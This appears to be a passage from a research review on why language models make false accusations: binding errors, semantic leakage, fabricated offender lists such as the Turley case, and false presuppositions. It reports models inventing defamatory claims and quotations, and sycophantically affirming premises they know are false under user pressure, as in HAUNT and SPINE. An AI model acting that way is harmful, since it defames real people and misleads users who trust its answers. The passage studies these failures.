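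- The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself. It is needed here because the position of "Ann" comes before "pie" and so can hold no information about it, but the position of "pie" can hold a pointer back to "Ann".

To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers copied internal information from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and arranged the lists so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer. In lists of 20 entries, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from entries close to the one it indicated.

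They summarised this in a formula for the score of entry i:

Yᵢ = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate, and the w terms are the mechanisms' strengths. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support exactly one entry. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also gives some support to neighbouring entries. The curve's width, σ, grows towards the middle of the list. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between the formula's predictions and the real probabilities was about 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for predictions based on position alone.

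If the lexical and reflexive signals are weak, the formula implies that a model will tend to confuse neighbouring entries. In notes about twenty employees, an auditor in the middle would most likely be confused with whoever comes just before or after her. Long gaps between entries increase the risk. When the researchers put about 10,000 tokens of filler between the entries, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first entry, and the lexical signal weakened too.

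### How often binding fails

One sentence about someone else can lead a model to use the wrong pronoun for a person. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) told models which pronoun a person used, then tested whether the models would use it again. The prompt might introduce a technician as "he" and then mention a customer who "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding one sentence about a second person cut accuracy by 34% on this task, on which people make virtually no errors.

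Newer models do much better when the text is simple. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for most models on sentences with one person and one object, such as "Alice prepares food." Accuracy was much lower when a sentence linked two people to the same object in different ways. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on these, while Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. "Reyes reported and Cole committed the fraud" has the same structure, and a model that mixed up the two people would accuse the whistleblower of the fraud.

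A model can give a wrong answer and still hold the right information. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 small open models eight invented pairings, followed by random text and a question about one pairing. They then trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's internal numbers. On questions that the models got wrong, the classifier still found the right answer about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random pick among the eight. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 97.9% of the questions correctly, so it made too few mistakes to analyse.

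When a binding fails, a model may still answer. In the long-distance tests of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models that failed usually named a wrong candidate from the prompt instead of declining to answer. If the test's variables were people, the same error would mean naming the wrong person.

Similar errors appear in practical tasks. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that chose the right tool for sending an email but sent it to the wrong Alex. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, includes "party confusion" among its error types, for example when a model swaps the two sides of a case. In a fraud case, the model could then identify the victim as the accused.

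### Whether larger or instruction-tuned models leak more

Four studies have compared leakage across model sizes or between base and instruction-tuned versions, with conflicting results. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) repeated the original 109 prompts on small Qwen models. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025) put an emotional but irrelevant sentence before the sentence the model had to complete. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) gave each model a secret word and asked it to write a story without mentioning or hinting at the word. A second model then picked which of two stories came from a given word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

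| Study | Larger models | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gonen and colleagues | No consistent trend (Llama 2 and 3, 7 to 70 billion parameters) | More leakage in all five pairs, statistically clear in four |
| Smilga | 69%, 75%, 83%, then 75% (Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion) | Tested only these |
| Köprü and colleagues | Fell from 83% to 69% (Llama base models, 1 to 8 billion) | Mixed |
| Holtzman and West | None at 3 and 8 billion, 84% at 70 billion (Llama) | No comparison |

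The results disagree partly because the tests count different things. Smilga's 3-billion-parameter model got the highest score largely because it kept repeating the colour in the prompt, which is closer to entrainment. Her smallest model had little leakage because it often wrote the same continuation whatever the prompt was. The secret-word test requires a model to work a theme into a whole story, which small models may not be able to do consistently.

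Gonen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that instruction tuning increases leakage because it rewards specific, informative answers, and "eucalyptus leaves" seems more informative than "pizza". Newer and larger models still leak. In the secret-word test, the second model picked the right story 78% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the stories and 79% when Llama 4 Maverick did, although the secret word never appeared in a story. For GPT-5.4 it did so 42% of the time, which is below chance and suggests that GPT-5.4 tended to steer its stories away from the word.

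### The objection that leakage is ordinary coherence

Smilga suggests that leakage may help keep a text coherent, since writers rarely put two unrelated sentences side by side. A person asked to continue "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" might well assume that the sentences are related and write "eucalyptus" as a joke. The Leak-Rate also counted some plainly legitimate continuations as leaks, such as "a green house" after a prompt that said the house was green.

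The objection points to a gap in the evidence. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as an "undue" influence, stronger than one would expect in natural text. But the Leak-Rate compares the model's answer with its own answer to a shorter prompt, not with what people would write. Their human judges rated how closely the answers related to the concept but did not complete the prompts themselves. Kumar and colleagues also say their pronoun test needs a human comparison.

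A user who asks "What is Dana Reyes known for?" wants a fact, though, so keeping to the theme of the conversation does not justify a leaked trait. If models can tell a factual question from a request to make something up, leakage should be weaker for factual questions, and the secret-word test gives some support for this. Stories leaked, but short jokes did not, and with one exception neither did five-paragraph essays, whose fixed structure leaves the model fewer choices. A short biography of an obscure person probably falls somewhere between an essay and a story.

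### From koalas to crimes

None of these studies measured whether mentioning one person's crime makes a model accuse someone else. The nearest example comes from Gonen and colleagues. Given "She is a music lover. Her nephew was accused of", GPT-4o continued with "stealing her prized vinyl collection". When the aunt loved cinema, the nephew was accused of pirating movies. The prompt already said the nephew was accused of something, so the example shows only that the aunt's hobby can influence what the model says he was accused of.

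In an example from Köprü and colleagues, the earlier text supplied only a mood. Given just "The painting reveals", a small Llama model wrote about ancient civilisations. When "She received an angry phone call" came first, the model wrote that the painting revealed "a dark secret about her husband's past". Across their tests, negative sentences influenced the tone of the answer more than positive ones did, particularly in base models. If that holds for chatbots, a conversation about crime would darken later answers more than one about koalas, though a dark tone is not the same as a specific accusation.

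Chatbots can also decline to answer, but most of these tests didn't allow it. Wang and Song asked for the occupation, age and country of a person whose description didn't include them, and allowed "cannot determine" as an answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it every time. Both sometimes guessed people's gender from their names, but a model that does this may still not guess that someone committed a crime.

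If an accusation shifted as much as gender did in the indirect condition, its odds would rise by a factor of 1.9, so a false claim that appeared in 1 of 10,000 answers would appear in about 1 of 5,000. This is far less than the 50-fold or larger increases that entrainment can produce for a single word. However, the gender figure comes from one short sentence, and ten minutes of conversation about embezzlers might have a larger effect.

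A direct test would be easy to build from the koala experiment. The prompt could be "Henry embezzled from his employer. Michael is known for", and the control could replace "embezzled from" with "retired from". The test would also need full questions, realistic names and the option to answer "I don't know" to reflect how people use chatbots.

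## What happens when a prompt lists offenders and asks for more

When a user asks for a list of offenders, the user supplies the accusation and the model supplies the names, the reverse of the embezzler chat. If a name does not belong on the list, the model has made a false claim about that person or organisation. In the spring of 2023, one such list wrongly included Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University.

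### The list that included Jonathan Turley

Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. He added, "please include at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles."

ChatGPT returned five examples. *Defamed by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2023) reproduces the fourth, which placed Turley at Georgetown University and described a former student's complaint of "sexually suggestive comments" and an attempt to touch her during a class trip to Alaska. It cited The Washington Post of 21 March 2018. Turley has never taught at Georgetown or taken students on a trip, and he says nobody has ever accused him of harassment.

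The Washington Post searched for the article and did not find it (*ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts*, 2023). It did find a story from the same month in which Turley talked about a former student, the lawyer Michael Avenatti. ChatGPT may have recombined fragments of real coverage like this, but that is a guess.

In June 2023, on the National Constitution Center's podcast *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and New Speech Frontiers*, Volokh said that two of the five stories had been in the news and that, as best he could tell, ChatGPT had made up the other three. Turley gives the same count in Fox News' *AI falsely accuses professor of sexual harassment, highlighting disinformation dangers*, calling three of the stories "clearly false".

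Other people then tried the same request. The College Fix, in *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct*, reported five examples, all with supposed newspaper sources. When The Washington Post tried it, the free version of ChatGPT declined to answer. (Later, as 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* describes, ChatGPT returned an error message when users asked about Turley by name.)

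Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation and listed among its sources a newspaper column in which Turley explained that the accusation was false. Bing apparently misread the column, repeating Turley's description of the accusation without his denial. ChatGPT had made the accusation without any article to draw on.

### The category, the number and the quotations

Volokh's request specified the accusation and asked for a minimum number of cases, with quotations. Similar requests from the same months left out some of these elements. Volokh describes two of them, both put to GPT-4, in *Large Libel Models*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. The last request in the table comes from *ChatGPT Has a Sexual Harassment Problem* (Palacios-González, 2023).

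| Subject of the request | Number demanded | Quotations demanded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment at American law schools | At least five | Yes | Five items, three of them false |
| Crimes by law professors | At least six | Yes | Six items, at least four apparently false |
| Scandals involving law professors | None | Yes | One real scandal, then an apparently invented one |
| UK philosophers accused of sexual harassment | None | No | Lists that mixed true and false names |

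False names appeared even when the request didn't demand a number or quotations, so asking about a category of offender can be enough to produce them. Once the user has specified the accusation, the model only has to supply names, and it tends to choose those its training connects with the profession or the subject. Palacios-González noticed that the false entries included some of the most famous living philosophers and academics who had published on sexual ethics. A colleague who asked a similar question got a different list, and nobody on it had publicly faced such an accusation.

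Asking for a set number of offenders could lead a model to add false names if it knows too few true cases. If it knows k true cases and always supplies the n requested, at least n − k must be false. Volokh found three false items out of five and at least four out of six, and both results would fit a model that knew two true cases. But nobody knows how many true cases the model knew, and one that chose names carelessly could produce the same results while knowing many more. Running out of true cases would also explain why ChatGPT kept adding invented names when Palacios-González kept asking for more.

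When a user asks for quotations, the model needs the exact words of a newspaper article, which it is even less likely to have stored than the case itself. In another exchange on The Volokh Conspiracy, ChatGPT had falsely reported that a man pleaded guilty to fraud. It declined to give a case number, but when Volokh asked for quotations, it invented three and attributed them to The Guardian, Reuters and The Washington Post. When he asked for a longer extract from the Reuters story, it added more invented details, including the years of the scheme and a sentencing date.

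These examples are not a controlled test, because the subjects, models and wording all varied. No known experiment changes only the number of cases requested. A researcher could easily run one by asking for two, five and twenty cases in otherwise identical words, with and without a request for quotations, and counting the false names. Until someone does, the separate effects of the number and the quotations are conjecture. The chatbots in these examples are also more than three years old, so their error rates may not apply to current ones.

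### How examples set a pattern

Turley's entry was the fourth, so the model wrote it with three completed entries in its context. If those entries each gave a school, a year, a professor and a quotation, they would have cued another entry of the same kind through induction, with the pattern coming from the model's own text.

A user can also supply the pattern with a *few-shot prompt*, which contains several solved examples followed by a new case. The model continues in the same way without further training. Developers write such prompts to show a model how to do a task, such as sorting product reviews, but someone who pastes in notes may write one by accident: "Cole: fraud. Ward: fraud. Lind: bribery. Reyes:". After three such entries, the model is most likely to write an offence next, even if the notes contain no evidence against Reyes.

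In 2021, Zhao and colleagues described two such biases in GPT-3. *Majority-label bias* is a tendency to choose the label that most of the examples have, and *recency bias* is a tendency to choose labels that appear near the end of the prompt. In the notes above, the majority label is "fraud" and the most recent one is "bribery". The GPT-3 tests used harmless tasks such as classifying reviews, so extending the findings to accusations is an inference. Replacing Reyes's name with a blank would show how much of the answer comes from the list alone.

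Repetition strengthens a pattern considerably in newer models too. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked seven small open models difficult science questions with four options each, after showing them the same wrong answer several times as if the model had given it. When Gemma 2 9B got a question wrong, it chose the planted answer 70% of the time after two repetitions and 99% after ten, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. However, the repeated answer was to the same question, so the models could simply copy it, whereas each entry in a list of offenders is about someone new.

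The same researchers asked three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims. Normally, fewer than 5% of answers departed from a model's usual position. The share rose to 18% when the user supported the opposite view, and to 28% when the opposite view was presented as the model's own earlier answer. The entries a chatbot has already written may therefore influence it more than the user's remarks do. On geometry problems, however, a wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by 39%, slightly more than the 37% drop caused by mistakes presented as the model's own earlier answers.

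### Whether one false answer leads to another

False entries may also make a model less accurate in general, so that after inventing a case about one professor, it is more likely to invent one about the next. A run of false answers in which each makes the next more likely is called an *incorrectness cascade*.

A toy model shows how such a run could start. Suppose a false answer follows a true one 1% of the time, and every answer after a false one is also false. Over a hundred answers, the chance of at least one error is about 63%.

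Real models are less easily led into error by earlier mistakes. In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues found that most of the models they tested still answered correctly after a series of wrong answers. A later experiment on GPT-3.5 found that wrong answers did lead to more wrong answers, but the effect built up gradually. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that its hypotheses and planned analysis were made public before data collection began.

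Each question in the experiment offered two options, as in "Apples are (red/blue)". GPT-3.5 answered one question after up to ten earlier ones, each with the wrong option entered as the model's own answer. The experiment used ten versions of the instructions, with 100 runs for each combination of instructions and number of wrong answers.

With seven of the ten versions, a single wrong answer made no significant difference. The error rate on the last question stayed below 10% until there were at least three wrong answers, then rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional wrong answer and reached about 70% after ten. An instruction to always answer correctly did not prevent this increase. Describing the model as superintelligent also made no significant difference.

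One of the other versions included an instruction to match the accuracy of the previous answer, and GPT-3.5's error rate passed 90% after only four wrong answers. This partly measures how well the model follows instructions, since it was required to follow a wrong answer with another. A user who asks a chatbot to continue a list in the same style gives a milder version of this instruction, though the user presumably doesn't want the errors.

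GPT-3.5 surely knew the colour of apples, and ten absurd answers in a row may have looked like a game in which the aim was to be wrong. A list of plausible but false accusations wouldn't suggest such a game, which might make the model less likely to add false claims of its own. But the model would also know little about the people accused, which might make it more likely to do so. The experiment can't show which difference matters more.

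Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task with no such game. Their models kept a running total over many turns, looking up a number for each new word and adding it. The researchers edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, and scored only whether the model did the next addition correctly. At turn 100, models were less accurate when the history contained more errors. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were unaffected.

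Reasoning did not protect against every kind of earlier error. In tests by Nam and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering but was still less accurate on geometry problems when the prompt contained a wrong answer to the same problem. A wrong answer that the model can copy may be harder to ignore than a mistake in an earlier step.

Pointing out the error may not be enough either. *Contextual Drag* reports that new attempts at a problem tended to repeat the structure of earlier failed ones, even when the model had feedback that those attempts were wrong. Something similar happened when Volokh asked ChatGPT for the source of the supposed guilty plea. It apologised, moved the plea from 2019 to 2018 and added a charge of identity theft, but kept the false claim that there had been a plea.

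### The objection that these prompts invite errors

Volokh asked for examples of wrongdoing, with names and supporting evidence. Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023) asked what had "prompted ChatGPT to even start down this road" and pointed to the request. Some commenters on Volokh's blog also complained that he had "primed" the model to look for something negative.

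The objection has force against any estimate of how common false accusations are. Volokh, in *Large Libel Models*, a law article with the same title as the blog post, wrote that these programs "routinely" invent defamatory allegations. But he had said in the podcast that he had no quantifiable data, and a handful of requests about misconduct cannot show how often other questions go wrong. (Whether a leading prompt reduces a company's legal liability is a separate matter.)

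Volokh replied in *Large Libel Model*, a later post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that people could plausibly ask such questions to find out the truth. They might be interested in misconduct in a profession, or have heard a rumour and want the details. A reader of Palacios-González's post added that people ask such questions before choosing a business or romantic partner. People also use chatbots for professional research. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told The Washington Post that a journalist had contacted her after using ChatGPT to find sources. ChatGPT had suggested Crawford and supplied a fake article title, date and quotations. This case involved no accusation, but the journalist was not trying to provoke an error.

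Volokh typed only his own name into Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to show that a search need not begin with wrongdoing to produce a false accusation. Bard gave a largely accurate answer but ended by calling him controversial and mentioning critics who found his views too extreme. He asked what the critics had said, then followed up on the replies. In its fifth answer, Bard falsely claimed that he had hired a student accused of sexual harassment. When he asked who had criticised him for it, Bard described a nonexistent 2018 New York Times article and an apology he never made.

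The session is good evidence that a model can make false claims without a hostile opening question. Priming may still have played a part, because Bard used the word "controversial" in its first reply and Volokh's later questions kept returning to it. An ordinary user curious about the word could have kept returning to it too.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated one part of this process in 22 open models of up to about 72 billion parameters. He asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and fixed the model's answer in advance. He then asked a different question about the same thing and computed

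log-odds(second answer is Yes | first was Yes) − log-odds(second answer is Yes | first was No)

The two conversations differed only in the single token of the model's first answer, so that answer must have caused any difference between the results. It shifted the second answer in every model, although for some pairs of questions a "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely. It also changed a model's internal activations in a similar way whatever the topic. Removing this change left at most 17% of the effect on the second answer, whereas removing a random pattern left most of the effect. Armstrong's questions were about foods, animals, activities and social groups, so applying the results to accusations against individuals is an inference.

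Volokh's own experience shows why a control is needed. After the exchange about the guilty plea, he entered the man's name alone in a new ChatGPT session, got similar false claims, and added the result to The Volokh Conspiracy. A colleague who had entered the name herself got no guilty plea. She told Volokh that his previous searches might have influenced the answer, and he deleted the result.

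## What happens when a question assumes the accusation

Volokh's requests named an offence and asked ChatGPT to find the offenders. A user can also name both the person and the offence, and ask for details of the criminal charge without first asking whether there was one. If there wasn't, the question contains a *false presupposition*, an untrue statement that it takes for granted.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) illustrates the problem using the question "How old is the king of France?" France has no king, so answering "65" accepts a falsehood that nobody stated. Linguists call this *accommodation*, in which the listener adopts the speaker's assumption and the conversation carries on.

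### Three questions about Dana Reyes

Suppose that nobody has ever accused Reyes of anything. A user could bring up the subject in three ways:

- neutral: "Has she been accused of fraud?"
- presupposing: "When was she charged?"
- insistent: "You told me earlier she was charged."

The neutral question leaves the answer open. The chatbot can correctly reply that it has no information about any such accusation. A flat "no" would claim too much, because a model with almost no information about Reyes can't rule out an accusation.

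If a user asks when Dana Reyes was charged, giving any date implies that she was. Replying "I don't know when she was charged" implies the same thing, although it looks cautious. A correct reply has to address whether she was charged at all, as in "I have no record of any charge against Dana Reyes."

The insistent version makes one claim about Reyes and another about the conversation. The chatbot can check the second claim against the transcript. If it never mentioned a charge, it should say so and add that it knows of none. If it did mention one, it should withdraw the claim, because its own earlier answer is not evidence. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember past conversations, includes questions of this kind, which use phrases like "Do you remember" to refer to invented memories. A chatbot fails if it builds on the memory instead of explaining that it has no such information.

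The insistent version may be the hardest to resist, since the models in the yes-or-no tests by Nam and colleagues yielded more often to a view presented as their own than to one presented as the user's. But the transcripts in those tests contained the answer, whereas here the chatbot has only the user's word for it.

Unlike the embezzler chat, a question that assumes an accusation gives the model some evidence, though it is weak. People who ask when someone was charged have often read about a charge somewhere. A chatbot can reasonably infer that the user has heard of one, but it shouldn't confirm the charge on that basis.

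### Senator Blackburn's complaint about Gemma

Even a neutrally worded question can lead a model to make a false accusation. In a letter to Google's chief executive on 30 October 2025, US Senator Blackburn (2025) complained about how Gemma, Google's family of open models, answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?"

Gemma answered that Blackburn had been accused of a sexual relationship with a state trooper during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate. It added that the trooper alleged she had pressured him to obtain prescription drugs and that the relationship involved "non-consensual acts". The links it gave to news articles led to error pages and unrelated stories. According to Blackburn, there was no such accusation or trooper, and the campaign was in 1998.

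Google responded the next day by announcing that it would withdraw Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, "to prevent confusion". Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*. In a statement quoted by India Weekly, Google named two problems that particularly affect small open models: hallucination and *sycophancy*, "where models tell users what they want to hear".

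A week later, Google's vice president for government affairs, Karan Bhatia, wrote to Blackburn that other names produced the same kind of error. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) quotes him as saying that problems arise when consumers use small models meant for developers "and when users enter a misleading premise."

The question in Blackburn's letter is whether an accusation exists, so strictly speaking it has no misleading premise. It does put the word "rape" next to her name, which could have made an accusing answer more likely. But if mentioning an accusation is enough to make a question misleading, nobody could safely ask such a model whether a rumour is true.

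Castro (2025), in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google’s AI*, reports that only the smallest version of Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, gave the false answer. That model answered almost identically when the question named Democratic senators instead, which is evidence against political bias and suggests that the accusation came from the question's wording rather than from anything the model had learned about Blackburn. A fuller control would also keep her name and change the question. Castro does not report how many times each model received the question, and a model that gives a false answer only occasionally could easily give none in a few trials.

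In a second letter, dated 19 November, Blackburn (2025) reported that Google's flagship model, Gemini, did not invent an allegation when asked the same question. She argued that Google therefore knew how to prevent the error and had chosen to release Gemma without the safeguards.

### Believing a premise, going along with it and failing to object

If a chatbot accepts a false charge against Reyes, the claim may be stored in the model's weights or may have come from the question. Asking the neutral question in a new conversation helps show which. In the table, "believes" means only that the model makes the claim even when no question assumes it.

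| What the model does | "Has she been accused of fraud?" (new conversation) | "When was she charged?" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the premise | "Yes, prosecutors charged her." | "In March 2021." |
| Goes along with it | "I have no record of that." | "In March 2021." |
| Fails to object | "I have no record of that." | "I can't find the date." |

Researchers also use follow-up questions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) asks a model a question whose answer should depend on whether it believes its earlier false claim or merely stated it. For Reyes, the question could be whether she would pass a background check. This test is less conclusive than asking in a new conversation, because the earlier answer is still in the transcript and the model may just be staying consistent with it.

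A reply that accepts a falsehood may still show where it came from. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) placed invented facts in a labelled part of the prompt. When an ordinary model used one of them, its reply almost always cited the prompt as the source. For Reyes, a similar reply would be "According to what you've told me, she was charged in March 2021." That wording warns the user, but the warning is lost if the user copies only the date into an email. A presupposition also has no label, so a model may be less likely to cite it.

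### Falsehoods the model can recognise

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested whether models accept falsehoods that they have already identified as false. Their method, HAUNT, has three stages:

1. *Generating.* A model writes two true and two false statements about a film or book.
2. *Verifying.* The model receives the statements without their labels and marks each one true, false or "I don't know".
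3. *Nudging.* In a conversation about the film or book, a user describes the model's two false statements as favourite scenes.

The researchers used 1,000 highly rated films and 1,000 popular novels from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Five commercial models wrote statements about all of them, 20,000 about the films and 20,000 about the novels. Each model also checked the other models' statements.

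| Model | Correct when verifying its own film statements | False film scenes accepted after the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few |

Most of the scenes that a model accepted were ones it had marked false in the second stage, so it was going along with the user rather than mistaking the scene for a real one. DeepSeek, for example, had invented a scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which the prisoner Red tries to escape in a laundry truck. When the user named this scene as a favourite, DeepSeek called it "gut-wrenching" and explained why it was so powerful. Gemini often praised the user's choice as well. The results for books were similar.

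Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek were about equally accurate at verifying the full set of film statements (91% to 92%), yet Gemini and DeepSeek accepted more than five times as many false scenes as Grok. A test that only asks a model whether Reyes committed fraud could therefore miss how the model responds when a user assumes she did.

HAUNT has no independent record of what happens in each film, so some of the "lies" may be true. In those cases the nudge would have corrected an error.

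In a simpler experiment, a user chatted about a film and then asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If the model didn't agree that there was one, the user insisted that the reference was explicit. Only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler by name. GPT-5 agreed that there was such a scene in 46% of films after the first message and in 68% after the second. Across 12 models, the average rose from 41% to 53%. Some models also invented dialogue, including a line about Hitler for *Fight Club*.

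GPT-5 accepted this vague suggestion far more often than the detailed false scenes, perhaps because it is harder to rule out a passing remark than a major event in the plot. No one has tested whether the same applies to questions about people. If it does, a chatbot might reject the premise of "When did Reyes go to prison?" but accept the premise of "What about that business with the auditors?"

Claude Opus 4 confirmed a Hitler reference in only 9% of films, but it also denied many real ones. Among films whose dialogue does refer to Hitler or the Nazis, it confirmed the reference in 30%, compared with 89% for GPT-5.

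### Premises about real organisations

A false claim about a political party's policy is closer to an accusation than an invented film scene is, because it misrepresents a real organisation. Lachenmaier and colleagues took the positions of four German parties on 38 policy proposals from an official voting advice website. For each position, they wrote direct and loaded questions in German. For example, the AfD, a far-right party, supports permanent border controls. A direct question might ask "Is it true that the AfD supports permanent border controls?" or whether the party opposes them. A loaded question might ask whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to border controls, which falsely assumes that the party opposes them.

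The researchers asked each of three models 882 loaded questions three times. Seven people then judged whether each reply accepted the false premise, rejected it or was too imprecise to classify.

| Model | Accepted the premise | Imprecise | Rejected it | Direct questions correct, answer yes | Direct questions correct, answer no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 89.5% | 63.6% |
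| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% | 80.1% | 43.1% |

The direct questions tested each model's knowledge. Each model gave six direct answers about each position, three to each version of the question. For positions where GPT-4o got all six right, it rejected the false premise in all three replies to 53% of the loaded questions. For positions where it got at most one right, it accepted the premise in all three replies to 85% of them.

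The Reyes case is most like those in which GPT-4o got two or three of the six right, which is what guessing would produce. In these cases, GPT-4o most often accepted the premise all three times, as it did for 41% of the loaded questions. It could have avoided this by saying it didn't know, which the judges counted as rejecting the premise.

Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this with *face-saving*, people's habit of avoiding open disagreement so they don't embarrass each other. Consistent with that comparison, GPT-4o and Mistral were much more accurate when the right answer to a direct question was yes, but a bias towards "yes" would produce the same gap without any imitation of politeness.

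GPT-4o also rejected false premises about the AfD more readily than those about other parties, sometimes even when its direct answers showed little knowledge of the party's position. How readily a model objects may therefore depend partly on whom the question names.

### Stronger wording and longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which might help it notice a false premise. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, using six models and about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming it.

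The table shows how often two of the models disputed false claims. The first figure is with little or no reasoning, and the second is with more reasoning. The examples adapt the five wordings to Reyes, who was not part of the study.

| Wording | Example for Reyes | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Can you check whether Reyes committed fraud?" | 79% → 79% | 83% → 84% |
| Mild | "I've heard that Reyes committed fraud. Can you tell me more?" | 68% → 71% | 78% → 79% |
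| Unequivocal | "Everyone accepts that Reyes committed fraud. What's the evidence?" | 63% → 67% | 75% → 76% |
| Writing request | "Reliable sources say Reyes committed fraud. Could you help me write an article confirming it?" | 51% → 61% | 62% → 70% |
| Writing demand | "Write a detailed report confirming that Reyes committed fraud." | 54% → 63% | 45% → 59% |

Reasoning helped most with the writing tasks and hardly at all with the neutral question. With reasoning on, the six models still failed to dispute 26% to 42% of false claims, averaged over all five wordings. In one case reasoning made things worse, lowering the share of false claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash disputed in writing requests from 74% to 68%.

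The two writing tasks change the kind of request as well as the strength of the presupposition, so a model that writes a one-sided article may just be following an instruction to argue a case. Accuracy also fell across the first three wordings, which is better evidence of the presupposition's effect because all three ask for information.

Stronger wording made models more likely to agree with true claims as well as false ones. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 80% of true claims when the question was neutral and 91% when the user demanded a report.

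Reasoning also made the models more decisive, which is a drawback when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, as with a rumour about Reyes. On partly true claims, where only a neutral reply counted as correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 18.5% without reasoning to 5% with it.

The researchers read 240 replies in which two open models had supported false claims. In 57%, the reasoning expressed uncertainty, but the model then usually made small errors while gathering supporting evidence and built on them. In 43%, the reasoning showed the model selecting favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. About 12% of the replies contained fabricated evidence, almost always because the user had asked for an article or report. A request for a report on Reyes's fraud could therefore lead a model to invent a court filing as well as repeat the accusation, though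 the study did not test claims of this kind.

### Pressure over several turns

A model may correct a false premise at first but accept it later if the user keeps disagreeing. In an example from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model denied that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous cramps. It maintained this through three rounds of objections, then endorsed the myth on the fifth turn.

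*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It began with 100 questions that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A second model played a confident but mistaken user who raised a new objection after every reply, for up to 25 turns. The tested model *collapsed* if it asserted the false premise in its own voice, without conditions.

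| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to give the correct position even in its first reply. In the remaining cases, the model started with the correct position but later gave in.

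The models' written reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of the collapses that the researchers could examine for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50% for Claude. DeepSeek gave in about the traffic lights on turn 12, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and had planned to add a correction. Its reply left the correction out. In cases like these, the correct fact was still available to the model, so it was going along with the user.

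The test is harsher than most real conversations because the simulated user never concedes and can choose from 24 tactics. When the user followed a fixed script of objections instead, DeepSeek's collapse rate at turn 5 was 20% rather than 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored all the replies, including its own, and a human checker agreed with its verdict on 86% of a sample from these conversations.

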